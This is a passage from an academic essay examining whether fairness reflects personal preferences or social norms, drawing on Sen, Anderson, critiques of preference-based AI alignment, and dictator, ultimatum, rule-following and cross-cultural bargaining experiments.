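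Bossert and Suzumura allow any norms on the list, as long as they leave something permitted on every menu. A modeller who writes the list after watching the guest can make any behaviour pass the test by prohibiting everything the guest didn't take. But if the list contains only the rule about last apples, the guest's choices can fail, because no strict ranking fits someone who takes an apple when there are two but refuses one when there are three.

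So redescription doesn't have to empty the theory of content, as long as the modeller measures the norm separately, as Krupka and Weber do. The first step therefore still holds, and so does Sen's stronger point that, without outside information about norms, the consistency axioms hardly restrict what a person may do.

### Commitment

Even if a modeller can fit the guest's manners into a ranking, the ranking may not show what she wants. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen had already distinguished two ways people take account of others. A person feels sympathy when someone else's welfare affects her own, for example when the thought of someone being tortured makes her feel ill. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks is right even though she believes another available action would leave her better off.

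Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is indignant and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend do well, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, because he thinks that whoever chooses first ought to leave the better one.

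Sympathy is easy to put in a utility function, since the other person's payoff can enter with a positive weight. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, calls it "less seditious" than commitment for orthodox theory, and thinks this is why commitment interested Sen more. Commitment breaks the link between what people choose and how well off they are. An economist who judged the first boy's welfare by the choice he would have made would wrongly conclude that he is better off with the small apple.

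A function with a term for norms, like the one in Krupka and Weber's model, can still predict the first boy's choice. But the word "preference" has several meanings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three: being disposed to choose one option over another, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. The first boy likes the large apple more, but he is disposed to take the small one and judges that he should. A data set that records only that he would take the small apple may be enough to predict his next choice between apples. But it is a poor guide to what would make him happy, and it doesn't show that he expects the same restraint from his friend.

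In a 2001 comment on Sen's work, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains commitment by how people see themselves. Someone who identifies with a group asks what *we* should do, and can reasonably follow a rule that is good for the group when everyone follows it, even if she would gain by breaking it alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everyone in their position reasoned as they do. A villager who stops watering her garden in a drought may be thinking this way. She knows that her own hosepipe makes no difference to the reservoir, and she needn't feel any particular sympathy for her neighbours.

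### How practices give fairness its content

Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) supports the second step more directly. She argues that people value things in different ways. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools, and social norms determine which conduct expresses which attitude. On this view, one can't work out what is fair from the amounts alone. A woman who gives $20 to the removal man who carried her sofa upstairs has paid him, but a friend who did the same job may be offended by the same $20.

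Roles matter for the same reason. An employer who divides a bonus equally among workers who did very unequal amounts of work may be treating some of them unfairly, while a father who divides a cake according to his children's school marks has misunderstood a father's role. A man who is both can follow different rules at home and at work without changing his mind about equality. He would say that the two roles call for different things.

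Anderson also doubts that people can always weigh different kinds of value on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take up this point with the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. If she neither prefers one option nor regards them as equally good, her ranking is incomplete.

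Charles Taylor's *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990) goes further by objecting to the assumption, common in welfare economics, that whatever is good about a society must consist of benefits to particular individuals. A dam fits this assumption because, although it protects either the whole valley or nobody, its value still lies in keeping each household's home dry. Taylor thinks relations of frank equality are different because they are good partly because people share an understanding that this is how they relate to one another. Nobody could enjoy that good if the others didn't share the understanding.

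A hospital waiting list shows why this might matter for allocation. Patients who know that everyone waits their turn get appointments, and they also know that the hospital counts each of them as an equal. If software produced exactly the same order by a rule that nobody could find out, every patient would still see the doctor on the same day, so the two cases would be identical in a model that includes only who gets what and when. The patients might well think they had lost something, though a defender of individual utility could reply that each patient has lost the assurance of equal treatment, and that the total loss is the sum of these individual losses. Taylor would reply that one can't describe that assurance without mentioning what the patients understand together. This seems right, but it concerns what people value, and one can accept it and still think that only individuals are ever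 better or worse off.

Edelman and colleagues similarly complain that preferences "reduce social meanings to private utilities". They distinguish rules that regulate an activity from rules that constitute it. A speed limit regulates driving, which would exist without the limit. The custom of bowing makes a movement of the upper body count as a greeting. Edelman and colleagues grant that a modeller can represent bowing by assuming that people find following the norm intrinsically rewarding or that they benefit from showing respect, but they think both explanations fit badly.

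The limitation is clearer when someone has to predict behaviour in a new place. A model with measured norms might correctly predict that people bow in Kyoto and shake hands in Munich. But unless it also represents both as ways to show respect, the modeller has no basis for guessing that a visitor who has to keep her hands free will look for a third way to show it.

People everywhere might still share some dislike of getting less than others for no good reason. But they would rely on their social practices to determine what counts as less and what counts as a good reason. The second step therefore holds in a modest form, in which social practices supply a good part of what fairness means in a given case, whether or not everyone shares an underlying preference.

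### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the argument against what they call preferentism in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Preferentists hold some or all of four views: that people act more or less as if maximising a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

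Their objection to the first view supports the third step. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges explains this, but so does a function that gives the value 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. The two functions fit the data equally well but give different predictions about what she will do next. To choose between them, the modeller has to assume something about what a shopper could sensibly want, because her purchases alone don't show this.

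An economist can answer that modellers always make such assumptions and can add reasons to the utility function. Helpfulness, honesty and equal treatment could each be a feature of an option, with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is useful but insufficient, because many values are not simple properties of an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributes to it. This makes helpfulness hard to compute, but a utility function could still include it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single function always trades one value off against another, which people sometimes can't do.

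The third step is therefore true of models that store only rankings, but not of every model with a utility function. The loss is also not always serious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale can serve quite well in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are generally willing to weigh quality against cost. The missing reasons become important when a developer applies answers from one setting to another.

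The fourth step is that preferences leave out the reasons that could justify them. Expected utility theory tells people how to pursue the ends they have. It doesn't tell them whether a democracy may give up equality for efficiency, to use an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Edelman and colleagues describe two groups who disagree about free speech. One ranks it above moderating harmful content because they think open argument helps people find the truth. The other ranks moderation higher because they put human dignity and safety first. The groups can argue about these reasons and may come to agree. If a system stores only the two rankings, their disagreement looks the same as one over tea and coffee. Similarly, a record of preferences before and after a society rejected slavery would show that they had changed, but would give no reason to call the change an improvement.

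A developer who uses people's rankings to decide who receives a kidney has to justify the decision to the patients who don't get one, even though many economists would reasonably say that rational choice theory was never meant to justify anything.

A developer might instead use "laundered" preferences, the ones people would have if they were well informed and free from distorting influences. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must then decide what counts as enough information and which influences distort, and that the preference ranking doesn't settle either question. When a man puts his career ahead of his family, the ranking is the same whether he is ambitious or is giving in to pressure from his colleagues. A laundering rule that discounts the ranking only when it comes from pressure depends on a view about which motives are properly his own. This is the hardest part of the argument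 to answer, and the fourth step holds.

Edelman and colleagues argue that writing the reasons down as plain text is not enough either. A developer may instruct a system to be helpful, and a student may then ask it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could help him pass by giving the answers, help him learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and the word "helpful" doesn't settle which. Edelman and colleagues would prefer structured models of value, which they describe as still mostly theoretical.

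### How much alignment research relies on preferences

These criticisms would matter less if few researchers held the views in question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how common those views are. They began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper and answered a set of questions about how it treats values.

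They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. About 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values they referred to. The annotators judged that 66 per cent of the papers had a thin conception of values and 3 per cent a thick one.

The last pair of figures is weak, because the annotators agreed on thin or thick only 52.8 per cent of the time, not far above chance. They agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, but the choice of starting papers affects that result. All four starting papers are closely tied to training AI systems on human comparisons of their outputs, so papers that cite them are especially likely to treat values as preferences. The survey gives good evidence that papers in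 this influential line of work rarely explain what they mean by values, but much weaker evidence about alignment research in general.

Smart and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to seeing values as individual, static and reducible to a single scale. A researcher can include a measured social norm in a utility function and measure the norm again a year later. Their figures support a different criticism, that researchers seldom say what they assume about values.

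### Thinness as a merit

A liberal defender of rational choice theory might accept all four steps and still want to keep the theory thin. The people who depend on a kidney programme include Catholics, atheists, utilitarians and people who have never thought about the matter. If the programme's designers consider only how these people rank the possible rules, they don't have to decide whose idea of a good life is correct. If the designers also judge people's reasons, they may give less weight to those whose reasons they find strange.

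Edelman and colleagues answer that a thick model can restrict the form of values without prescribing their content, much as grammar restricts how sentences are built but not what they say. But they also want their models to separate legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, passing fads and addictions, and people disagree about where those lines fall. A man may regard his wish to be buried beside his grandparents as a solemn obligation, while the person who designs the survey regards it as a harmless taste. A model that sorts such wishes into values and tastes loses some of the neutrality that made thin models attractive.

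The thin procedure isn't fully neutral either, because somebody has to choose the question and decide whose answers count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which people are asked whether they would enjoy an AI model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but many of them might say no if asked whether such a model ought to exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that if most people judging a system's outputs don't notice certain forms of discrimination, counting everyone's judgements equally will let that discrimination through.

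Researchers can therefore record people's reasons even when people disagree about what is good, though a public body should be careful about which of those reasons it acts on. A kidney programme could ask people why they favour the longest-waiting patient and publish the answers, so that voters know what they disagree about. It could still decide the matter by a vote in which every ranking counts equally.

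### Custom and dissent

The second step doesn't show that fairness is only a local habit, though some readers think it does because people learn their idea of a fair share from their parents and neighbours. People learn arithmetic from others too, and where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish someone who follows a norm merely because it is convenient from a feminist who wants to uphold a norm of equality. The feminist's commitment is thoroughly social, but it would be odd to say it isn't hers. A developer who threw out every socially formed preference would have very few preferences left to work with.

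But a social origin doesn't justify a value either, and this is a serious difficulty for the thick account. Suppose sons in a village get more food than daughters, and nearly everyone there calls this fair. If local practice determines what "fair" means, a daughter who calls it unfair has misunderstood the word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive and can shape people's preferences against their own interests, so they can't treat agreement with local practice as the final test.

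The best answer is that a practice usually includes reasons as well as rules, and people can use the reasons to criticise the rules. If the villagers say that sons eat more because they do heavier work, a daughter who carries the same loads can ask for the same portion. She doesn't need a standard from outside the village to make her case, although she might have one. The fourth step is worth defending because a model that recorded only the villagers' ranking could not represent her argument.

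The answer depends on whose reasons the modeller collects. If she learns what fairness means in the village by interviewing the fathers, her account of the custom may be detailed and sympathetic but leave out the daughter's objection. A survey that simply asked everyone to rank the two ways of dividing the food would have included the daughter's answer.

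## Laboratory experiments on whether fairness follows outcomes or norms

If people care only about who ends up with what, adding an option they don't want should not change their choice. For example, a dictator who would rather pass $2 than keep everything should still pass $2 when the experimenter also lets her take money from the other player. Several experiments test predictions like this one by changing the context in which money is divided while changing the amounts as little as possible.

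### Dictators who can also take

List ran his experiment with students at the University of Maryland in 2005. At baseline, each player had $5 and the dictator had another $5, any part of which she could give to a stranger in another room. Of the 24 dictators in this baseline group, 71 per cent gave something. Another 46 dictators had the same choice but could also take $1 from the other player, and only 35 per cent of them gave anything. Of the 50 dictators who could take up to $5, 10 per cent gave. Another 47 could also take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity, and 6 per cent of these dictators gave.

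Inequity aversion predicts that 71 per cent would still give when taking is possible. Before passing anything, the dictator has $10 and the other player has $5. If her β (the weight on being ahead) is above 1/2, she passes $2.50, which leaves both with $7.50. Taking $1 would widen the gap, which she would like even less than passing nothing, so the new option shouldn't tempt her. A dictator with β below 1/2 would take the dollar, but she would have given nothing at baseline. A curved version of the utility function leads to the same prediction, because a dictator likes a result less the further it is from her preferred gift.

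A different ranking of outcomes could explain why a dictator stops giving once she can take $1, but only if she then takes it. She might, for example, like taking $1 best, passing $2 second and passing nothing third. No fixed ranking would lead her to switch from passing something to passing nothing, since she could have done either at baseline. List's averages imply that only about a fifth of the dictators who could take $1 did so, while about 45 per cent neither gave nor took, compared with 29 per cent who passed nothing at baseline. In groups this small, that rise could be chance, so the experiment is strong evidence against inequity aversion and weaker evidence against fixed rankings in general.

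List suggests that the option to take money changed what it means to pass nothing. In the baseline game, passing nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, but when she could have taken money, it shows some restraint. That might matter to her because a different norm applies, or because she wants to look unselfish, perhaps to herself, and can now do so without giving any money away. List acknowledges that his data can't show which of these explanations is right.

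The dictators with earned money had the same options as those who could take up to $5 of unearned money. Hardly anyone gave in either group, so earning the money mainly affected taking. With unearned money, the median dictator took $4.50. With earned money, 66 per cent neither gave nor took, and 28 per cent took something. List had paid dictators $10 and the other players $5 for the same half-hour of work, yet only three dictators gave any of their pay away. Whatever norm most dictators were following, it protected both players' earnings but did not lead them to correct the unequal pay.

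In a similar experiment published in 2008, the economist Nicholas Bardsley let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two. He too found that people were less willing to give when they could take. He suggested that giving in dictator games may be an artefact of the experiment, because a student who receives money from an experimenter, along with a list of ways to give it away, can guess that the study is about giving. On this reading, her $2 gift shows how she behaves when someone in authority hints at generosity, but is weak evidence of how she treats strangers otherwise. List similarly wonders why students who send cash to anonymous strangers in laboratories so rarely do so elsewhere.

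But people are sensitive to context outside the laboratory too. Krupka and Weber point out that someone may tip at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant. We don't usually dismiss her tips as an artefact of the setting. If a researcher could measure what people think is appropriate in each place, and those judgements predicted who tips where, the variation would be a regular part of behaviour.

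### Paying people to report a norm

Krupka and Weber tested whether their ratings of appropriateness could do this, using two versions of the dictator game. In the giving version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the taking version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow every division from 10/0 to 0/10, so a dictator who wants $8 for herself can give $2 in the first or take $3 in the second. This makes the test cleaner than List's, where being able to take also gave dictators new outcomes to choose from.

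To measure the norm, Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people who never played either game. Each read a description of one game and rated all eleven actions on the four-point scale. They then drew an action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in the session. A respondent who sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10, but expects most others to rate it "very inappropriate", therefore has the best chance of earning the bonus if she gives that rating too.

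The payment alone doesn't guarantee that the answers describe a norm, since respondents could all earn the bonus by ticking the first box every time. But they can't talk to one another, so they need some shared guide, and the question directs them to their shared sense of what is appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because unsure respondents would have had an obvious reason to expect others to choose it. They also considered whether respondents were predicting behaviour instead. If so, the ratings would mean that respondents expected nearly every dictator to split the money evenly, which is far from what dictators do.

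Scored from −1 to 1, the average ratings for some of the divisions were as follows.

| Dictator / other player | Giving version | Rating | Taking version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | give nothing | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 / $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 / $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | leave things alone | 0.93 |

People approve less of taking than of giving, even when the result is the same, and the difference is largest for the divisions in the middle. A dictator who departs from the even split therefore loses more approval in the taking version of the game, but once she has taken $3, she loses little more by taking everything. Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would split the money evenly in the taking version, and that those who didn't would be more likely to keep everything.

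They then ran both versions with 106 other students, who divided real dollar bills between two envelopes in a hallway where nobody could see how much they left. Leaving aside nine people who gave away more than half, 17 per cent split the money evenly in the giving version and 37 per cent in the taking version. Among those who kept more than half, 40 per cent kept everything in the giving version and 52 per cent in the taking version. Recipients received an average of $2.46 in the giving version and $3.11 in the taking version. A model in which people care only about final amounts predicts no difference on any of these measures.

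Krupka and Weber used the choices to estimate how much money people would give up to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. In this experiment it was $5.66, or about $2.83 for each point on the scale. With that weight, keeping $10 in the giving version is worth 10 − 0.80 × 2.83 = $7.73 to the average dictator, an even split $7.46 and the 8/2 division $6.75. In the taking version, the same three divisions are worth $7.45, $7.63 and $6.10. The even split is now worth more than keeping everything, and the 8/2 compromise is even less attractive than before. Divisions with higher values should be more common.

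The method also helps explain an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could decline to play. Someone who declined received $10, and the other person received nothing and never learned that there had been a game. More than half of the dictators declined, and average sharing fell by about half. Declining leaves both people with the same money as playing and keeping everything, but respondents rated declining −0.07 and keeping everything −0.82. Bicchieri's prediction about a recipient who never learns of the game is consistent with these ratings.

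In List's experiment, respondents rated passing nothing at −0.75 at baseline and at −0.26 when the dictator could also have taken $1. This supports List's guess that the extra option made passing nothing more acceptable, though Krupka and Weber analysed only these two of the experiment's treatments. Dictators here would give up an estimated $2.67 to behave appropriately, less than the often-quoted figure of roughly $5 from pooling all three experiments, possibly because they had only $5 to divide. Weights from the $10 games predict too much fair behaviour when only $5 is at stake, and Krupka and Weber agree that much larger stakes would probably require different weights. The pooled figure therefore applies to people like these students, playing for similar stakes.

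The results don't show whether people avoid taking because others disapprove of it. The dictators may have personally disliked taking other people's money, and the respondents may have given it a low rating because they felt the same way. Krupka and Weber's two versions separate outcomes from actions very well, but are less effective at separating shared norms from widely shared personal feelings.

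### Obeying a rule that helps nobody

To test whether a person's sensitivity to norms carries over from one situation to another, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov first measured it in a task that affected no one else. A stick figure walks across a computer screen and stops at five red traffic lights. The participant starts with €8 and loses €0.08 every second. Each light turns green after five seconds, so waiting at all five costs her €2, but she can make the figure walk on at any time. The instructions tell her that the rule is to wait for green, and give no reason.

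In the experiment, 62.5 per cent of participants waited at every light. A selfish person should not wait, and neither should an inequity-averse one, because waiting affects nobody else's payoff. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov replaced the sentence about the rule with a plain description of when the lights change, only 12.5 per cent waited at every light.

They then compared waiting times with behaviour in four games, including a public-goods game and a trust game. In the public-goods game, each of four people receives 50 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a common account. Every token in the account pays half a token to each member, so a contribution helps the group but costs the contributor half of what she puts in. In the trust game, one player can send up to 80 tokens to another, the experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the other player decides how much to return.

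| Game | Behaviour of people who waited longer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | kept contributing when grouped with others like them | clear, but only in sorted groups |
| Trust | returned more, but did not send more | moderate |
| Dictator | gave somewhat more | weak (correlation 0.19) |
| Ultimatum | at the extremes, rejected higher offers; no clear difference in the offers they made | very weak |

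The public-goods result is the most informative. Without telling the participants, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped the rule-followers, who had waited longest at the traffic lights, with one another and put everyone else in separate groups. Both kinds of group contributed 58 per cent of their tokens in the first round. By the tenth, the groups of rule-followers contributed 64 per cent and the other groups 29 per cent. In mixed groups, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found no relationship between waiting longer and contributing more, as they would have if waiting were simply a sign of generosity. They think rule-followers obey a norm of contributing as long as others do, so they keep contributing only when grouped together. Their direct test of that explanation is only marginally significant.

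The ultimatum results are harder to interpret. Offers did not clearly differ between rule-followers and rule-breakers, which is consistent with the norm-dependent model because fear of rejection can make anyone generous. Even the rule-breakers offered more than the strictest rule-followers gave as dictators. The model does predict a difference among responders, but it appears only at the extremes. The seven people who had waited longest demanded an average of €5 out of €16, compared with €2 for the seven who had waited least. Across all responders, the correlation between waiting time and the amount demanded is close to zero.

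One reason for the weak results may be that most people got full marks on the test, so it couldn't distinguish them very well. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov later tried a simpler task, in which the rule was to put virtual balls into the bucket that paid less, and found a correlation of 0.41 between following the rule and giving in the dictator game. Bardsley could object that some students do what experimenters seem to want, whether at a traffic light or with a partner's money. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that description and argue that doing what an experimenter seems to expect is itself a way of following norms. This is a reasonable explanation of why people give in laboratories, but it is less helpful for using those gifts to predict behaviour when no experimenter is present.

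Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, repeated the traffic-light test on a much larger scale, with 14,034 participants across all their experiments, most of them American online workers. Participants faced one light and started with 20 units, worth $1, which fell by one unit per second. Those who waited for green gave up about half of what they could have earned. In the baseline versions, between 55 and 70 per cent waited. The rate was 70 per cent among people who went straight to the task and 58 per cent among those who first had to answer questions about how their earnings worked, so some people probably obeyed because they had not thought about the cost. In an abstract version with no traffic light, 60 per cent followed the rule.

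Gächter and colleagues then tried to separate the motives. They asked participants what they would do if various proportions of other people disapproved of breaking the rule, or if various proportions followed it. As the proportion who disapproved rose from less than a fifth to more than four-fifths, the share of participants who would wait rose from 40 to 60 per cent. The same change in the proportion who waited raised it from 36 to 60 per cent. Social expectations added 20 to 23 percentage points. To measure social preferences, they told some participants that breaking the rule would cancel a $1 donation to the Red Cross, which added 7 points. A little over a fifth of people said they would wait whatever others did or thought.

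The 20 to 23 points come from moving nearly everyone else from one side to the other, while the 7 points come from a single dollar for a charity, so the figures don't show that expectations matter three times as much as concern for others. The second number might have been much larger if breaking the rule had cost another participant a day's wages. Answering the same question for five levels of disapproval may also suggest to people that their answers should differ. Gächter and colleagues collected the data between 2014 and 2018 and didn't register their hypotheses in advance.

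A more realistic version of the experiment supports the view that expectations matter. Gächter and colleagues let participants watch the recorded movements of up to six other people. When all six broke the rule, 55 per cent of participants still waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody. Watching other people obey made little difference. The rule in these experiments had nothing to do with fairness, though, and participants had no one to share with. The results make it more plausible that a dictator might pass $2 because she thinks it is the socially accepted thing to do, but they don't show how often dictators give for that reason.

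### Evidence for stable personal preferences

A defender of personal preferences can accept most of these results by dropping the assumption that people care only about outcomes. Korenok and co-authors have defended one such view, impure altruism, as an explanation of giving in dictator games. An impure altruist cares how much money the recipient ends up with and also gets satisfaction from the act of giving. If she also dislikes taking, she will treat Krupka and Weber's two versions differently regardless of what other people think.

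The simplest form of this explanation has more trouble when the experimenter adds an option. A dictator who enjoys giving $3 can still do so when she is also allowed to decline the game or take a dollar. She should enjoy it as much as before, so she should keep giving. If an impure altruist stops, her feelings about a gift must depend on what else she could have done. That is possible, but the modeller then has to find out how they depend on the alternatives, and respondents' ratings of those alternatives are an obvious source of evidence.

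Better evidence for stable preferences comes from experiments that keep the situation the same and change the price of giving. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller reported a series of dictator games that varied the cost of giving the other player a dollar, to test whether people's choices were consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. Suppose a woman divides $10 evenly. In the next game she has $8, and the experimenter doubles whatever she passes. If she passes only $1, leaving $7 for herself and $2 for the other player, her choices are inconsistent. In the first game she could have kept $7 and given him $3, but she chose $5 each. In the second she could have passed $2.50, leaving $5.50 for herself and $5 for him, which is better for her than the even split and no worse for him.

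Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, note that Andreoni and Miller found most of their subjects consistent in this sense. So people don't give at random but respond to what a gift costs and achieves. This is evidence against any theory in which a norm simply prescribes an amount. It is compatible with norm-dependent utility, however, because a person who weighs money against appropriateness also stops behaving appropriately when it costs too much. Subjects in every game decided how much to give a stranger, so the games can't show whether they would rank the outcomes the same way when deciding how much to take.

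List's results also give some evidence that people show restraint even when the situation changes. At baseline, 71 per cent of dictators passed something to the other player. When dictators could take $1, about four-fifths declined to. When they could take $5 of unearned money, at least half left the other player some of it, and when the money was earned, 72 per cent took nothing. Each person took part in only one treatment, so we can't say that the same people would have held back every time. But anyone who argues that generosity disappears as soon as the experimenter stops hinting at it has to explain why so many students took less than they were allowed to.

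Blanco and colleagues set a harder test for a theory of personal preferences by having the same 72 students play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. The students played each game once, without learning what anyone else had done. The researchers inferred α, the weight on being behind, from the lowest ultimatum offer a student would accept. To infer β, the weight on being ahead, they asked each student to choose between £20 for herself with nothing for the other player and various equal amounts for both. If she is indifferent between £20 for herself and £11 each, then 20 − 20β = 11, so her β is 0.45.

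These weights imply what she should do in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets £14 if both cooperate, but a player who defects on a cooperative partner gets £17 and leaves the partner £7. If the other player has already cooperated, defecting is worth 17 − 10β to her and cooperating is worth 14. She should cooperate if her β is above 0.3, so the student with a β of 0.45 should cooperate. Blanco and colleagues found that inequity aversion predicted the group's behaviour quite well but often failed to predict what individuals did.

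The model can fit the group's behaviour without fitting that of individuals. If 60 out of 100 students have a β above 0.3 and 60 cooperate, the model fits the group perfectly, even if many of the cooperators have a low β. Blanco and colleagues think the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. A student may reject low offers out of pride and cooperate because she keeps her side of a bargain, without having a general attitude to inequality that explains both.

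But a single choice is a noisy measure, and students might have been more consistent if they had played each game ten times. Blanco and colleagues also dropped eleven students whose answers didn't yield a definite α or β, although they found that including them didn't change the conclusions.

Norm-based models have not done much better at predicting individual behaviour so far either. The correlations that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found between waiting time and behaviour in the dictator and ultimatum games are as weak as any in Blanco and colleagues' results. Some evidence suggests that norm sensitivity is a lasting trait. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people did the ball-sorting task twice, a month apart, and tended to follow the rule to the same extent both times. Like the consistency that Andreoni and Miller found, however, this is stability within a single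 task. With either kind of model, researchers can predict how a few hundred people will divide money more reliably than what a particular person will do in an unfamiliar game.

### What brief games can reveal about the origin of norms

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov call the origin of norms the most important question their research leaves unanswered. Experiments like these can show which norm people already hold and which details of a situation bring it to mind. They can also show small changes in norms as they happen. When Gächter and colleagues let people watch others break the traffic-light rule, those people came to see breaking it as less inappropriate, but they saw following it as just as appropriate as before.

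Students may regard an even split as the most appropriate division for several reasons. They may have absorbed the rule from their parents, as Parsons would expect. They may have learned it from years of dealing with people they would meet again, as Binmore thinks, and apply it out of habit to strangers they won't meet again. Or humans may have evolved a dislike of unequal shares, which the norm merely puts into words. All three explanations predict that students will rate the even split highly. It is hard to tell them apart with an experiment on strangers who meet once, because such an experiment leaves out the upbringing and repeated dealings through which the norm might have developed.

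These games also give players very little of the power that a landlord has over a tenant. The experimenter picks the dictator at random, and the role lasts a few minutes. The dictator can't persuade the other player that her share is fair, or punish him later for saying it isn't. If powerful people shape what others regard as fair, such an experiment would show the resulting norm but not how they shaped it.

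The experimenter has the most power in a laboratory experiment, deciding how much everyone starts with and what the rules are. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light experiment, a one-sentence rule given without justification raised the share of people who waited for green from 12.5 to 62.5 per cent. Participants may have shared an understanding that people in a study should follow its instructions, or they may have deferred to whoever was in charge. Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that an authority set the rule in their experiments too, whereas many social norms emerge as people learn from one another.

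Participants may also agree partly because they have similar backgrounds. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov note that most of their participants came from Western Europe, which probably made it easier for them to recognise the same norm. Krupka and Weber drew their respondents from the participant pools of three American universities. Even if nearly all of these respondents consider an even split very appropriate, a researcher can't tell whether people who grew up trading, farming or hunting under other institutions would agree.

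## Comparisons of fairness across societies and institutions

Researchers gave adult Hadza foragers in Tanzania and adults from the fishing community of Sanquianga, Colombia, about a day's wage and let them share any part of it with an anonymous member of their own community. The Hadza gave 26 per cent on average and the people of Sanquianga 47 per cent. Students at Emory University in the United States gave 32 per cent.

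Economists and anthropologists collected these figures from games played in fifteen societies. An earlier round, also in fifteen societies and published in 2001, had found large differences in ultimatum offers. But its methods varied from place to place, and responders rejected too few offers for researchers to tell why proposers offered what they did. For the second round, the researchers chose adults at random in each community, read out translated scripts, and asked every responder in advance which offers they would accept. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) uses the results to test whether societies differ only in how much their members dislike inequality.

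### One number for each society

People played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. In the third-party punishment game, one player divides a sum with another, and a third player has a separate amount equal to half that sum. The third player can give up a tenth of the sum to have the divider fined three times that amount.

Barr and colleagues use a curved version of inequity aversion. If the sum counts as 1, a person's utility in a two-player game is

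U = own share − (α/4) × (gap between the shares)².

Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's α, this α applies equally to being behind and being ahead. A dictator does best by giving 1/2 − 1/(2α), or nothing if α is below 1. The average Hadza gift therefore implies an α of about 2.1, and the average Sanquianga gift an α of about 16.7. The table uses α from the dictator game to predict the other games for six of the societies, applying Barr and colleagues' formulas to the average gift. All figures except α are percentages of the sum.

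| Society | Dictator gift | Implied α | Ultimatum offer: predicted / actual | Lowest offer accepted: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 26 | 2.1 | 26 / 26 | 19 / 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 26 | 2.1 | 26 / 27 | 19 / 7 |
| Gusii (Kenya) | 33 | 2.9 | 33 / 40 | 22 / 38 |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 35 | 3.3 | 35 / 25 | 23 / 30 |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 41 | 5.6 | 41 / 51 | 28 / 37 |
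| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 47 | 16.7 | 47 / 48 | 35 / 12 |

The model predicts offers fairly well. Across the societies, average ultimatum offers rise almost one for one with average dictator gifts. However, in every society but one, the same people made both decisions, one after the other, and some may have repeated their first choice, which makes this weaker evidence for the model.

The third-party game is a better test, since most of its dividers had not made an offer before. The model predicts that the threat of a fine will lower offers, because with three people to compare, the gap between the first two matters less. Average offers were lower, at 32 per cent compared with 37 per cent in the dictator game. The model also predicts that very inequality-averse people will reject offers well above half. Some responders did, mostly in societies where dictators gave a lot. Reciprocity can't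 easily explain these rejections, because a generous offer is not unkind, but they could reflect a norm that anyone who accepts a large gift owes something in return.

The model is much worse at predicting rejections and fines. The lowest offer that people would accept is not clearly related to how much dictators in their society gave. Tsimane and Hadza dictators gave the same amount, but Hadza responders demanded more than three times as much as Tsimane responders. Barr and colleagues can statistically reject the predicted threshold in only three societies, but with about 30 people in each role, their test could detect only large errors. The model also implies that dividers will always offer enough to avoid a fine. But when Barr and colleagues matched every divider with every third party in the same society, 30 per cent of the pairs led to a fine, including about half of the pairs among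 the Gusii and Maragoli.

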